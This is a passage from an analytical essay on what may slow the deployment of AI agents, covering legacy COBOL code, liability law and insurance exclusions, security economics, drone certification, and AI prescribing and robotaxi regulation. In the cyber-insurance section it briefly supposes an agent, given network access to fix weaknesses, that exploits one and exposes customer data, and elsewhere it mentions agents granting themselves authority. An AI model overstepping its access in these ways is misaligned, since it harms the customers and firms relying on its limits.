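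Surveys by companies that sell software or advice usually report more dramatic numbers. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three quarters of business leaders are adopting agents but only a "small minority" have them in meaningful production. This may well be true, but the article doesn't give the number of respondents or define "agent", and Forrester sells advice on closing the gap it describes.

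OpenAI, which advertises its coding tool for modernising programs in the old language COBOL, says about 40 percent of banks still rely on COBOL, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). Backbase, which sells banking software, gives a similar figure for the share of banking systems, which is a different measure because one bank may have hundreds of systems. Both companies benefit if banks think they have a problem, and neither figure shows how many banks have failed to deploy an agent because of COBOL.

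### Whether agents can replace the old code

The fourth premise of the argument for delay is that agents cannot quickly remove the obstacles themselves. Old code is a natural test of this premise, because current agents are better at programming than at most other work.

COBOL dates from the late 1950s, and few programmers still know it. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic described in a post how its coding agent, Claude Code, could analyse old COBOL programs, trace how they depend on each other and document them. Shares in IBM, which makes mainframes, fell 13.2 percent that day, their worst daily fall since 2000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*. The fall shows that investors took the threat seriously, but not that any bank had replaced its mainframe.

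IBM responded the same day in *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), arguing that translating code is very different from modernising a platform. The distinction is sound, although IBM has an obvious interest in drawing it. The insurer's refund program exchanges data with the insurer's bank, accounts and claims department, and even a perfect translation would have to work with all of them on the night the insurer switches over. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems because replacing the system is harder*, also attributes COBOL's survival to the business rules and data links around the code, and reports that the market is moving toward modernising these systems gradually instead of replacing them outright.

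AI has shown some signs of success in updating older systems. Brazil's largest bank said AI had cut the time needed to move its overnight mainframe programs by up to 70 percent, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026). This is the bank's own figure for the best case. The bank checked every business rule that the AI extracted from the old code, and the new code passed its security and quality checks the first time. PYMNTS also reports that the president of Cisco, the network equipment company, is testing whether two people with an unlimited AI budget can rewrite 98 percent of its old code within 24 months. The result may not arrive until late 2028.

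Companies have little reason to publicise failed conversions, so a controlled test shows more about what goes wrong. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) tested Claude Code on software that shopping malls had relied on for more than two decades. The software was written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Claude Code had one attempt to convert each of 12 features to a modern language, with no human corrections. Before the test, Alves, the engineer who maintained the software, went through the old code by hand and listed 331 business rules and database operations. He then checked how many worked the same way in the new version.

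The agent reproduced 92 percent of the behaviour of simple features, such as a list of product brands, but only 47 percent of the behaviour of the two most complex ones. One of those calculated each shop's water and energy use, and the other sent purchase requests through several levels of approval. A refund program with spending limits and special cases for finance companies is more like these two than the brand list, and the insurer could not use it if half its rules were missing.

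The agent took less than five minutes on average to write the code for a feature, and even complex features cost only about $10 each. But checking the code required an engineer who knew the old system well enough to list its rules, and such engineers are scarce at firms with 40-year-old mainframes.

These results understate what agents can do. The test used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and a real project would allow more than one attempt. On OpenAI's internal test of moving databases between systems, GPT-6 Astra completed 63.9 percent of tasks, compared with 42.7 percent for the company's previous model. OpenAI designed that test itself, but the improvement is clear enough that forecasters shouldn't assume agents will remain bad at this work for long.

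Faster coding shortens some parts of a replacement more than others. Suppose a bank's replacement project takes five years, with two spent writing and testing code and three spent agreeing on rules, moving customers' data, training staff and switching over. If AI cuts only the coding time by 70 percent, the project still takes 3.6 years. If AI cuts everything by 70 percent, it takes 1.5 years. The true figure for an ambitious bank is probably between these, and it should fall as agents do more of the work besides coding.

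The insurer also doesn't have to replace the mainframe before using an agent. An agent can already use the mainframe through its screen interface, and a coding agent can help build a small API for payments. If the insurer is determined, the old system alone probably delays its refund agent by months rather than years, so the fourth premise looks weak for this obstacle.

### What cheaper programming leaves undone

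Coding agents can reduce several of the six obstacles for a firm like the insurer. They can write connectors and logs, and add delays that make mistakes easier to reverse. They can also work out some meanings that were never documented. An agent that examined 30 years of refunds might notice that those marked F always went to a finance company, and then find the line of code that sends them there.

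The agent would find it harder to establish what the insurer ought to do. Suppose the old program also charges a $25 fee to customers who cancel in December. The code shows that the fee exists, but it could be a deliberate policy, a forgotten promotion or a mistake that has overcharged people since 1994. Someone at the insurer has to decide whether the new program should keep the fee.

The same difficulty arises in testing. The insurer could run ten million past transactions through the old and new programs and compare the results. If 99.99 percent matched, 1,000 would still differ. Some of the differences would be new errors, and others would be corrections of old ones. An agent could sort them and recommend an answer for each, but the insurer would have to accept the recommendations and turn off the old system.

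An agent can draft a policy that would let it issue refunds of up to $1,000 without a clerk's approval, and produce evidence that its error rate is low, but it can't give itself that authority unless somebody has set up the system badly. Whether the insurer grants it depends partly on who would pay for errors. Forrester calls the cost of making every automatic action defensible to an auditor a "trust tax", and thinks it is currently too high.

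Deciding to take responsibility can be quick, though. The FAA spent years writing a rule for all drone operators, but an insurer's managers could approve a refund limit in one meeting. They might start at $50, compare a month of the agent's refunds with a clerk's, and raise the limit. Other insurers could refuse to do the same for a decade without stopping them. The fourth premise holds in the sense that agents still need someone's consent, but for ordinary office work thousands of firms can give it. That fits Scott Alexander's argument that the most aggressive adopters set the pace.

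### Why software is easier to open than airspace

Most of the four conditions that slowed drones apply only weakly to an office mainframe. The agent shares records with clerks, but the insurer can copy those records and let the agent practise on the copy. A drone company has no separate airspace where it can practise encounters with real crop dusters. The insurer can also test the agent on years of past refunds over a weekend, whereas drone companies had to collect much of their evidence in flights that the FAA restricted.

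Mistakes are also usually less serious. A misdirected $800 refund is annoying but recoverable, so the insurer can accept some errors and learn from them. But a hospital's drug records or a power station's controls may be just as old as the insurer's mainframe, and an error there can kill someone. Deploying agents will probably take longer in those places, even if the programming is no harder.

Clerks have no legal priority over the agent, and if the two compete for mainframe time, the insurer can buy more computing capacity.

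Limited human attention is the condition that carries over best from drones to AI agents. An air traffic controller can safely handle only so many aircraft, just as a clerk can properly check only so many refunds. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that review became harder to keep up as AI output grew, and one company subject to safety rules required two people to review code. An insurer's pilot project with 50 refunds a day may work well because a careful clerk looks at each one. At 5,000 a day, the insurer has to hire more clerks, check only a sample, or trust the agent. Better programming tools don't help much with that choice, and they will force more firms to face it sooner by making agents cheaper to connect.

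## Liability and insurance

An insurer whose AI agent pays an $800 refund by mistake loses its own money, so it has a reason to be careful even without a law. Liability matters when the agent's mistake harms somebody else. Whether liability delays a deployment depends on how much of that harm the firm expects to pay for.

### When liability changes the decision

A firm that cares only about its average profit should deploy an agent if

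*B* > *p* × *H* × *s* + *I*

Here *B* is the expected benefit per year, *p* is the chance of a harmful failure in that year, and *H* is what the failure would cost everyone it hurts. The firm pays a share *s* of that cost, and *I* is any extra it pays for insurance.

Suppose a company that manages apartment buildings wants an agent to run the heating in 2,000 of them. The agent would save $1 million a year. But each year there is a 2 percent chance that it turns off the heating in a cold spell and burst pipes do $60 million of damage to other people's property, which averages $1.2 million a year. Deploying the agent would lose the company money on average if it had to pay for all the damage, but would save it money if it expected to pay for less than about 83 percent.

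| Who pays for the damage | Company's average yearly cost | Worth deploying? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for everything | $1.2 million | No |
| The agent's developer agrees to pay half, at no extra charge | $600,000 | Yes |
| The company has only $10 million, and then goes bankrupt | $200,000 | Yes |
| The company's existing insurance pays all but the first $1 million | $20,000 | Yes |
| The insurer excludes damage caused by AI | $1.2 million | No |
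| A new AI policy pays for everything, for a $1.5 million premium | $1.5 million | No |

A contract that shifts liability to the developer changes the company's decision only if the developer underestimates the risk. A developer who understood the risk would charge at least $600,000 more for the agent, leaving the company no better off. The company can reduce its liability more easily through contracts with people who have little say in the terms, such as tenants whose leases limit what they can claim.

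The small company deploys the agent because it cannot lose more than it owns. The tenants and owners bear the other $50 million of damage.

Losing insurance reverses the decision because the insurer had set the earlier premium before anyone thought of AI agents, so the company paid nothing extra to cover the new risk. An insurer that knowingly prices the risk has to charge more than $1.2 million on average to stay in business. Most companies also dislike a small chance of ruin more than the inequality allows for, so a lack of insurance could stop some deployments that look profitable on average.

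Liability can also encourage safer deployment. Suppose a simple thermostat that turns the heating back on at 5°C, whatever the agent does, would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2 percent. A company that pays for all damage could then gain $880,000 a year by deploying the agent, so it would pay up to that much for the thermostat. The small company would pay only up to $180,000 a year, and the company with free insurance up to $18,000.

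### Drone accidents and ordinary negligence law

The law on drone accidents needed few new ideas. A drone usually has an identifiable operator, and most drones must now broadcast an identity signal. Someone hit by a falling drone can sue the operator for negligence, as they could sue a careless driver. The kinds of accident are also familiar, such as a drone falling on a person, damaging a car or colliding with an aircraft. A drone's weight and speed limit the damage it can do to people on the ground. Insurers already sold aviation policies and could adapt them, although Part 107 does not require operators to buy insurance.

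The need for prior permission probably delayed drones much more than liability did. Hobbyists and businesses both risked a lawsuit if they hurt someone, but only businesses had to wait for permission. Part 107 ended that wait without changing negligence law. The commercial fleet then grew quickly, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had not been the main obstacle.

The comparison is imperfect because a business has more money to lose than a hobbyist, and because it covers only flights within the operator's sight. A company making thousands of deliveries a day over people's houses takes on a larger risk, but so few American companies had permission for such flights that nobody could observe how many would have been deterred by the risk of lawsuits alone.

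### Responsibility for what an AI system does

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within the 90 days, and did not get a refund.

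Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

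The Air Canada decision suggests that a firm will struggle to deny responsibility for a system it has given its customers to use. But a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, and this case concerned a wrong answer rather than an action taken by an agent. Rivers also had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so the decision does not make companies liable for every chatbot error.

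California has barred that argument since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences, including those based on causation and foreseeability. The heating company could no longer blame its agent, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". If most judges would have rejected the argument anyway, as Rivers did, the statute has increased companies' expected share of losses only slightly.

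The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to "after 8 December". Products already on the market stay under the previous rules, which date from 1985.

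Under the revised directive's strict liability rule, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving a defect in an AI system can be very hard. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume that it exists unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The same applies to the link between the defect and the damage. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape their liability to the injured person.

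But the directive leaves considerable gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. In the heating example, a tenant could claim for a ruined sofa, but a dentist on the ground floor could not claim for ruined equipment. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could be important for AI because developers often cannot predict how a system will behave. Member states can remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

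These rules put liability mainly on the agent's developer, not on the company that manages the buildings. The developer may therefore release the agent later or charge more for it, while the management company has less reason to hesitate to use it.

The proposed AI Liability Directive, a second European law, would have covered more of the claims against firms that use AI. It dealt with damage caused by fault, and would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and, in some circumstances, required courts to presume causation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the Commission dropped it on 6 October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page also records the withdrawal. A tenant who wants to sue the management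 company for using an agent carelessly must therefore rely mostly on national law.

### Agents on other companies' websites

An agent can also get its user or developer into legal trouble by using a website whose owner objects. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that the Assistant used customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

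On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the technical setup mattered. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed it.

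The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent. On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

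The ruling removes one obstacle for agents that work through a user's screen, at least for now. But the judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws. Cooley notes that the result might differ for a company that controls its agent more closely or whose servers contact the website directly. Amazon could still sue under contract or tort law, and it can still set terms for its own customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for those customers, who may be the ones breaking Amazon's terms if they count as the website's users.

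### Insurers start to price AI

Until recently, many companies were insured for AI accidents without having asked for it, because their standard liability policies did not exclude them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering 20 years ago. Insurers responded by excluding those losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

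Insurers are starting to do the same with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and finished work. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. These requests do not show how many customers have lost cover.

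The broad wording excludes harm "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including computer code. The heating agent would almost certainly count as such a system if it used a language model, even though burst pipes have little to do with generated text.

Lyons explains that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly adjusted camera system on a production line might approve a whole run of faulty goods before anybody noticed. Drone insurers face this problem less, because most drone accidents happen one at a time. An insurer with 1,000 drone customers can expect a fairly steady number of claims each year, but if 1,000 customers all use the same AI model, one flaw could make them all claim in the same week. The insurer would need enough money to pay all those claims at once, even if this rarely happened.

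Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), based partly on interviews with eight executives, found that most of these insurers were clarifying their policies instead of adding exclusions. The policies still fit agents badly, because most are written for a security event, such as a hacker breaking in or an employee stealing data. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, there may be no hacker and no unauthorised login. Some executives said that insurers were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many firms at once, and for expensive decisions by agents that were working as designed.

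New policies are filling part of the gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for problems such as a model that performs worse than promised or produces false information. In October 2026 a San Francisco startup called Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can see what an agent does should be able to price the risk better than one that relies on a questionnaire.

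Most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally in a podcast covered by *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Her company aims to supply insurers with the evidence to price AI risk, so she has a reason to emphasise the gap. But if she is right, a company whose general policy excludes AI often has no other cover for it. Some of these companies will delay deploying agents. Others will not notice the exclusion until they make a claim, so it will not slow their deployment.

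### A model in which better AI leads to less use

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. In the model, firms give more capable systems more access and more power to act, which increases the risk of a security breach.

The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (*α*) and how much to spend on security (*d*). Its profit is

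(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

The AI's capability is *θ*, and *μ* measures how ready the firm is to use it. The second term is the rising cost of reorganising work around AI. The third is the expected loss from a breach, which equals the chance of a breach, *α*/(*α* + *d*), times the damage, *λαθ*. The severity of breaches, *λ*, depends partly on how well the firm separates its data and limits what each system can reach.

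If *λθ* is greater than 1, the firm does best by spending *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1) on security. The remaining breach losses average *α*√(*λθ*). Together, these cost 2√(*λθ*) − 1 for each unit of deployment, and the most profitable level of deployment is

*α** = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*)

A small increase in capability adds benefits at a rate of 1 per unit of deployment and security costs at a rate of √(*λ*/*θ*). While *θ* is smaller than *λ*, the costs grow faster, so the firm deploys less as the AI improves. Once *θ* exceeds *λ*, the benefits grow faster and deployment rises again. (If *λθ* is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on security and the formula is different, but deployment still falls with capability whenever *λ* is above 1.)

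Choi illustrates this by setting *μ* at 2 and scaling *λ* to IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, which were $9.77 million in healthcare and $3.48 million in retail.

| Capability (*θ*) | Deployment in retail (*λ* = 0.71) | Deployment in healthcare (*λ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

The table's units are arbitrary, so it shows the shape of the response and does not estimate how much AI any hospital uses. The shop deploys more AI with every increase in capability. The hospital cuts back until capability reaches 2, and a hospital with a system at 0.5 would profit from replacing it only if the new one is above 4.5.

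The main assumption is that an agent's access grows with its capability. If the hospital gives a better system no more access than the old one had, the effect disappears. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 percent of organisations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed, but acknowledges that such surveys do not show that privileges rise with capability. An insurer that lets its agent make refunds only through a limited interface largely avoids the problem.

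The model also covers a single period, in which the firm cannot change *λ*. In it, attackers do not adapt, competitors do not put pressure on the firm, and AI does not help with defence. Attackers who adapt would probably make firms more cautious, while competition and AI-assisted security would probably make them less cautious.

The later part of the curve is more worrying for the argument about delay. Once the AI is capable enough, the hospital deploys more of it even if the controls have not improved, because the benefits have outgrown the expected losses. Each breach would by then do more damage. This kind of calculation therefore delays the most capable systems least, although the argument depends most on delaying those.

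### Harm that firms do not pay for

Choi's hospital also counts only its own losses. If breaches also hurt patients and other organisations, the hospital will deploy more AI than is best for society as a whole. In Choi's illustration, outsiders lose one and a half times as much as the hospital does. At a capability of 2, the hospital chooses a deployment of 1.00, but a regulator who controlled deployment but not security spending would choose zero. For a financial firm whose breaches cost outsiders as much as they cost the firm, the firm chooses 1.84 and the regulator would choose 0.26.

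Liability is supposed to make firms pay for the harm they cause. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand, and its insurer may insist on precautions. Critics' objection that liability acts only after the harm is therefore partly unfair, but it is much stronger for harms that seldom lead to payment.

If an agent overcharges a million customers by $5 each, it does $5 million of damage, but hardly anyone will sue over $5. Moffatt went to a tribunal over C$880, and many people would not have bothered even for that. Someone who loses money because several firms' agents reacted to one another may never learn which firm's agent started it, and so won't know whom to sue. And a firm cannot pay for harm that far exceeds its assets. It might even put a risky agent in a small subsidiary so that a disaster would bankrupt only the subsidiary.

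Supporters of liability reply that governments can combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, as many countries do in some form for drivers. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. Compulsory insurance pays for harm when the firm responsible is too small to pay. If the heating company with $10 million had to carry $60 million of cover, its insurer would charge at least $1.2 million a year, and the company would either do without the agent or install the thermostat.

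The revised European directive provides much of the first half of this remedy, but it does not require insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a national scheme. Neither half of the remedy does much for a customer who lost $5 or a person who cannot identify the agent responsible. Compulsory insurance also has an upper limit, so it leaves out the largest disasters.

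It also depends on insurers being able to estimate the risk. If they can only place the heating agent's yearly chance of disaster between 0.2 and 5 percent, a fair premium could be anything from $120,000 to $3 million. A cautious insurer would charge close to the higher figure or refuse coverage. If every insurer refused, compulsory insurance would work as a ban, and the company would need an insurer's permission to use its agent, much as a drone operator needs the FAA's.

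## Certification and licensing

If a regulator refuses to approve an agent, the company can't turn to a competing regulator, as it might with insurers, and using the agent without approval is illegal. Aviation has one of the most developed systems of approval before use. In the United States, the FAA approves the design of an aircraft, certifies the company that operates it, and licenses the people who fly and repair it.

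The FAA approves aircraft designs, air carriers and pilots separately because a sound aircraft can still crash if the company neglects maintenance or the pilot misjudges a landing. Before issuing a type certificate for a design, the FAA must find that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets minimum standards. It must issue an air-carrier certificate if it finds that the company "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". Pilots take written and practical tests.

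Autonomous systems don't fit neatly into either the approval of aircraft or the licensing of people. A learned system that flies an aircraft does the pilot's job, but the FAA would examine it as equipment. An examiner who watches a pilot cope with a few emergencies trusts the pilot to deal sensibly with others. Nobody extends that trust to equipment, whose engineers have to specify what it will do and show that it does it.

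### From a requirement to a line of code

A delivery drone might need to fly home when it has lost its control link for ten seconds, its battery is above 30 percent, and it is not already landing. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA accepts for airborne software, the engineers write this down as a requirement, break it into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which tests check it. An inspector can then trace any line of code to its requirement and any requirement to its tests. The engineers have to justify or delete any line that serves no requirement.

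DO-178C requires more evidence where a failure would do more harm. It has five levels, from software whose failure could destroy an airliner to software with no effect on safety. At the top level, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The drone's three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough: one where all three conditions hold and the drone flies home, and three where exactly one condition fails and it does not.

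This method assumes that people have written down the behaviour they want. The developers of a neural network that detects aircraft in camera images can write the requirement "detect a crop duster at one mile", but no line of their code deals with crop dusters. The network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set in training. The code that multiplies those numbers is short, and processing a single photograph may run every line of it. An inspector who confirms that the tests ran every line therefore learns almost nothing about what the network will do with the next photograph.

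A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent that passes a test may fail the same test the next time. After updating conventional software, engineers retest the altered code and whatever depends on it. But retraining can change all of a neural network's weights at once, so engineers cannot be sure that any earlier result still applies, and AI laboratories release new models several times a year.

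Engineers could instead run the system for a long time and count the failures. If it runs for *n* hours without one, the highest plausible hourly failure rate *p*, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators generally want fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is much of the reason aviation relies on traced requirements.

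Sometimes engineers can put a small conventional program around the neural network, like the thermostat that overrode the heating agent. They can certify a program that keeps the drone above 100 feet over a road whatever the network outputs. But this works only if they can state the danger as a simple rule, such as "never prescribe anything outside this list" rather than "never prescribe the wrong drug."

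### How delivery drones got approval

Part 107 spares small drones flown within sight most of this, because it requires no airworthiness certificate. Delivery companies had to use a process written for small airlines. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, each company goes through all five phases of air-carrier certification and also needs an exemption or waiver to fly out of sight. The FAA then approves each operating area. It has completed more than 20 environmental assessments of individual delivery proposals, and every one found no significant impact. That consistency makes the assessments an obvious candidate for shortening, although companies may have changed their plans beforehand to get that result.

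UPS Flight Forward was the first company to receive a standard air-carrier certificate for drones. It made its first delivery under the certificate in September 2019, taking medical supplies across a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina, according to the FAA's *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*. The FAA had certified seven drone carriers by the end of 2025, roughly one a year.

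Several of these companies were flying before the FAA had certified their aircraft, although a type certificate would normally have to come first. Matternet's M2, which carries two kilograms up to 20 kilometres, was the first non-military drone to earn one. AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* reports that the evaluation took four years, during which operators were already using the M2 and several other models commercially under an exemption.

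The FAA also wrote special criteria for individual designs. Its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), proposed for the M2, relied heavily on demonstrations, for instance that the operator could regain control after losing the link. Wing's drone got final criteria in January 2024. The FAA proposed that applicants "verify by test all software that may impact the safe operation" of the drone. An article in the aviation magazine Vertical asked why the rule was so lax. Tests only show that software works in the situations tested, whereas DO-178C also requires a reason for each line of code. But a neural network can pass a test even though nobody can trace its behaviour, so the laxer rule is the one that a learned system could satisfy.

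Part 108 would go further. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards written by industry and accepted by the FAA, and would not need a type certificate. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each on a simple permit, except over areas in the two highest of five population-density categories. A company with a larger fleet or heavier drones, or one flying over denser areas, would need an operating certificate, which would require a formal safety management system and closer supervision.

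| What the FAA checks | Airline | Delivery drone now | Part 108 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Type certificate | Type certificate or exemption | Manufacturer's declaration, which the FAA accepts |
| Software | Requirements traced to code and tests | Mostly tests of functions that affect safety | Depends on the industry standards |
| Company | Air-carrier certificate | Air-carrier certificate, plus a waiver or exemption for BVLOS | Permit or operating certificate |
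| People | Licensed pilots and mechanics | Licensed remote pilots | Company trains its staff, who need no pilot licence |

### Whether drones met the standard

Drones mostly did not meet the old standard, and the FAA is replacing it. That may be reasonable, because nobody is on board and the proposed limits on weight, speed and location reduce the harm a crash could do. But the limits would still allow a 1,320-pound drone to fly at up to 87 knots, at which speed it has about as much kinetic energy as a family car at 63 miles an hour. Under a permit, a drone that heavy could fly only in the least populated areas, but a company with an operating certificate could ask to fly it elsewhere.

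The flight tests would not prove much by themselves. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA suggested a minimum of 150 flight hours without a failure. By the formula above, this shows only that the drone probably fails less than once in 50 hours, or once in 300 deliveries if each takes ten minutes. At one failure in 300 deliveries, a company making 3,500 deliveries a day, about as many as Zipline now makes in America, would have almost 12 failures daily. The true failure rate could be far lower, few failures would hurt anyone, and the drone would also have to meet design standards. But the public would be relying mainly on those standards and on early commercial experience.

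The FAA already accepts manufacturers' declarations of compliance for some flights over people and for Remote ID. The Remote ID record is not very reassuring, since beacons that meet the standard vary widely in range, and Flying mentions a 2025 study for the FAA that also found problems with their performance. The fault seems to lie in the standard's requirements, so the manufacturers' declarations may all have been honest.

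The trade association AUVSI welcomes "self-declarative compliance" because it allows faster approvals. CSIS is more worried about what happens after approval. It finds that the proposal contains little on maintenance compared with the rules for workshops that repair crewed aircraft, and it warns against allowing routine flights without enough inspectors.

Certification can therefore stop delaying a technology before engineers solve the technical problem. They still cannot trace a neural network's behaviour to written requirements, but regulators can ask for something else. Anyone who expects certification to hold back AI agents until they become as predictable as flight software assumes that regulators will keep requiring this traceability.

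### Prescribing in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Supervision loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines.

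Utah's arrangement is closer to a drone waiver than to a type certificate, because the state allows a narrow use, watches it closely, and uses the results to decide whether to relax supervision. If the physician finds no serious mistake in 500 patients, such mistakes probably affect fewer than 0.6 percent of patients. But a mistake that harms one patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500. That seems tolerable for acne cream but would not be for blood thinners. The estimate also holds only if the system stays the same. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 450th patient, most of the reviews would cover a system no longer in use.

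The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) estimates that medical AI systems matching human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years before widespread use. That estimate includes the time needed for regulatory approval, fitting the system into clinics and training physicians, so certification accounts for only part of the delay.

Some of that time produces useful information. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, points out that a model can do well on old records without changing what doctors do or improving anyone's health. Epic's sepsis tool was an example. Researchers registered 695 trials involving language AI between 2022 and 2025, up from 246 in the previous four years. Automated control of blood glucose moved from closely monitored feasibility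 studies to home systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and the analysis treats this history as both a roadmap and a warning about how long safe autonomy takes. One trial now compares an autonomous anaesthesia system with expert anaesthetists.

### Driverless cars on California's freeways

On 11 November 2026, California withdrew Waymo's permission to run driverless cars on freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

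The same article gives Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. No drone maker has nearly as much evidence. The analysis is strong evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about rare situations such as a closed freeway. It is also limited evidence about deaths, because American drivers kill someone roughly once every 80 million miles and would have caused only three or four deaths over that distance.

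California had given Waymo permission for particular uses, so it only had to decide whether the cars should be on freeways that month, not whether they were safe in general. The repair may take longer than the ban did. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

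### Europe's high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act applies to many occupations outside aviation and medicine. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, and pricing life and health insurance. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider has to assess its risks, document how it works, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it.

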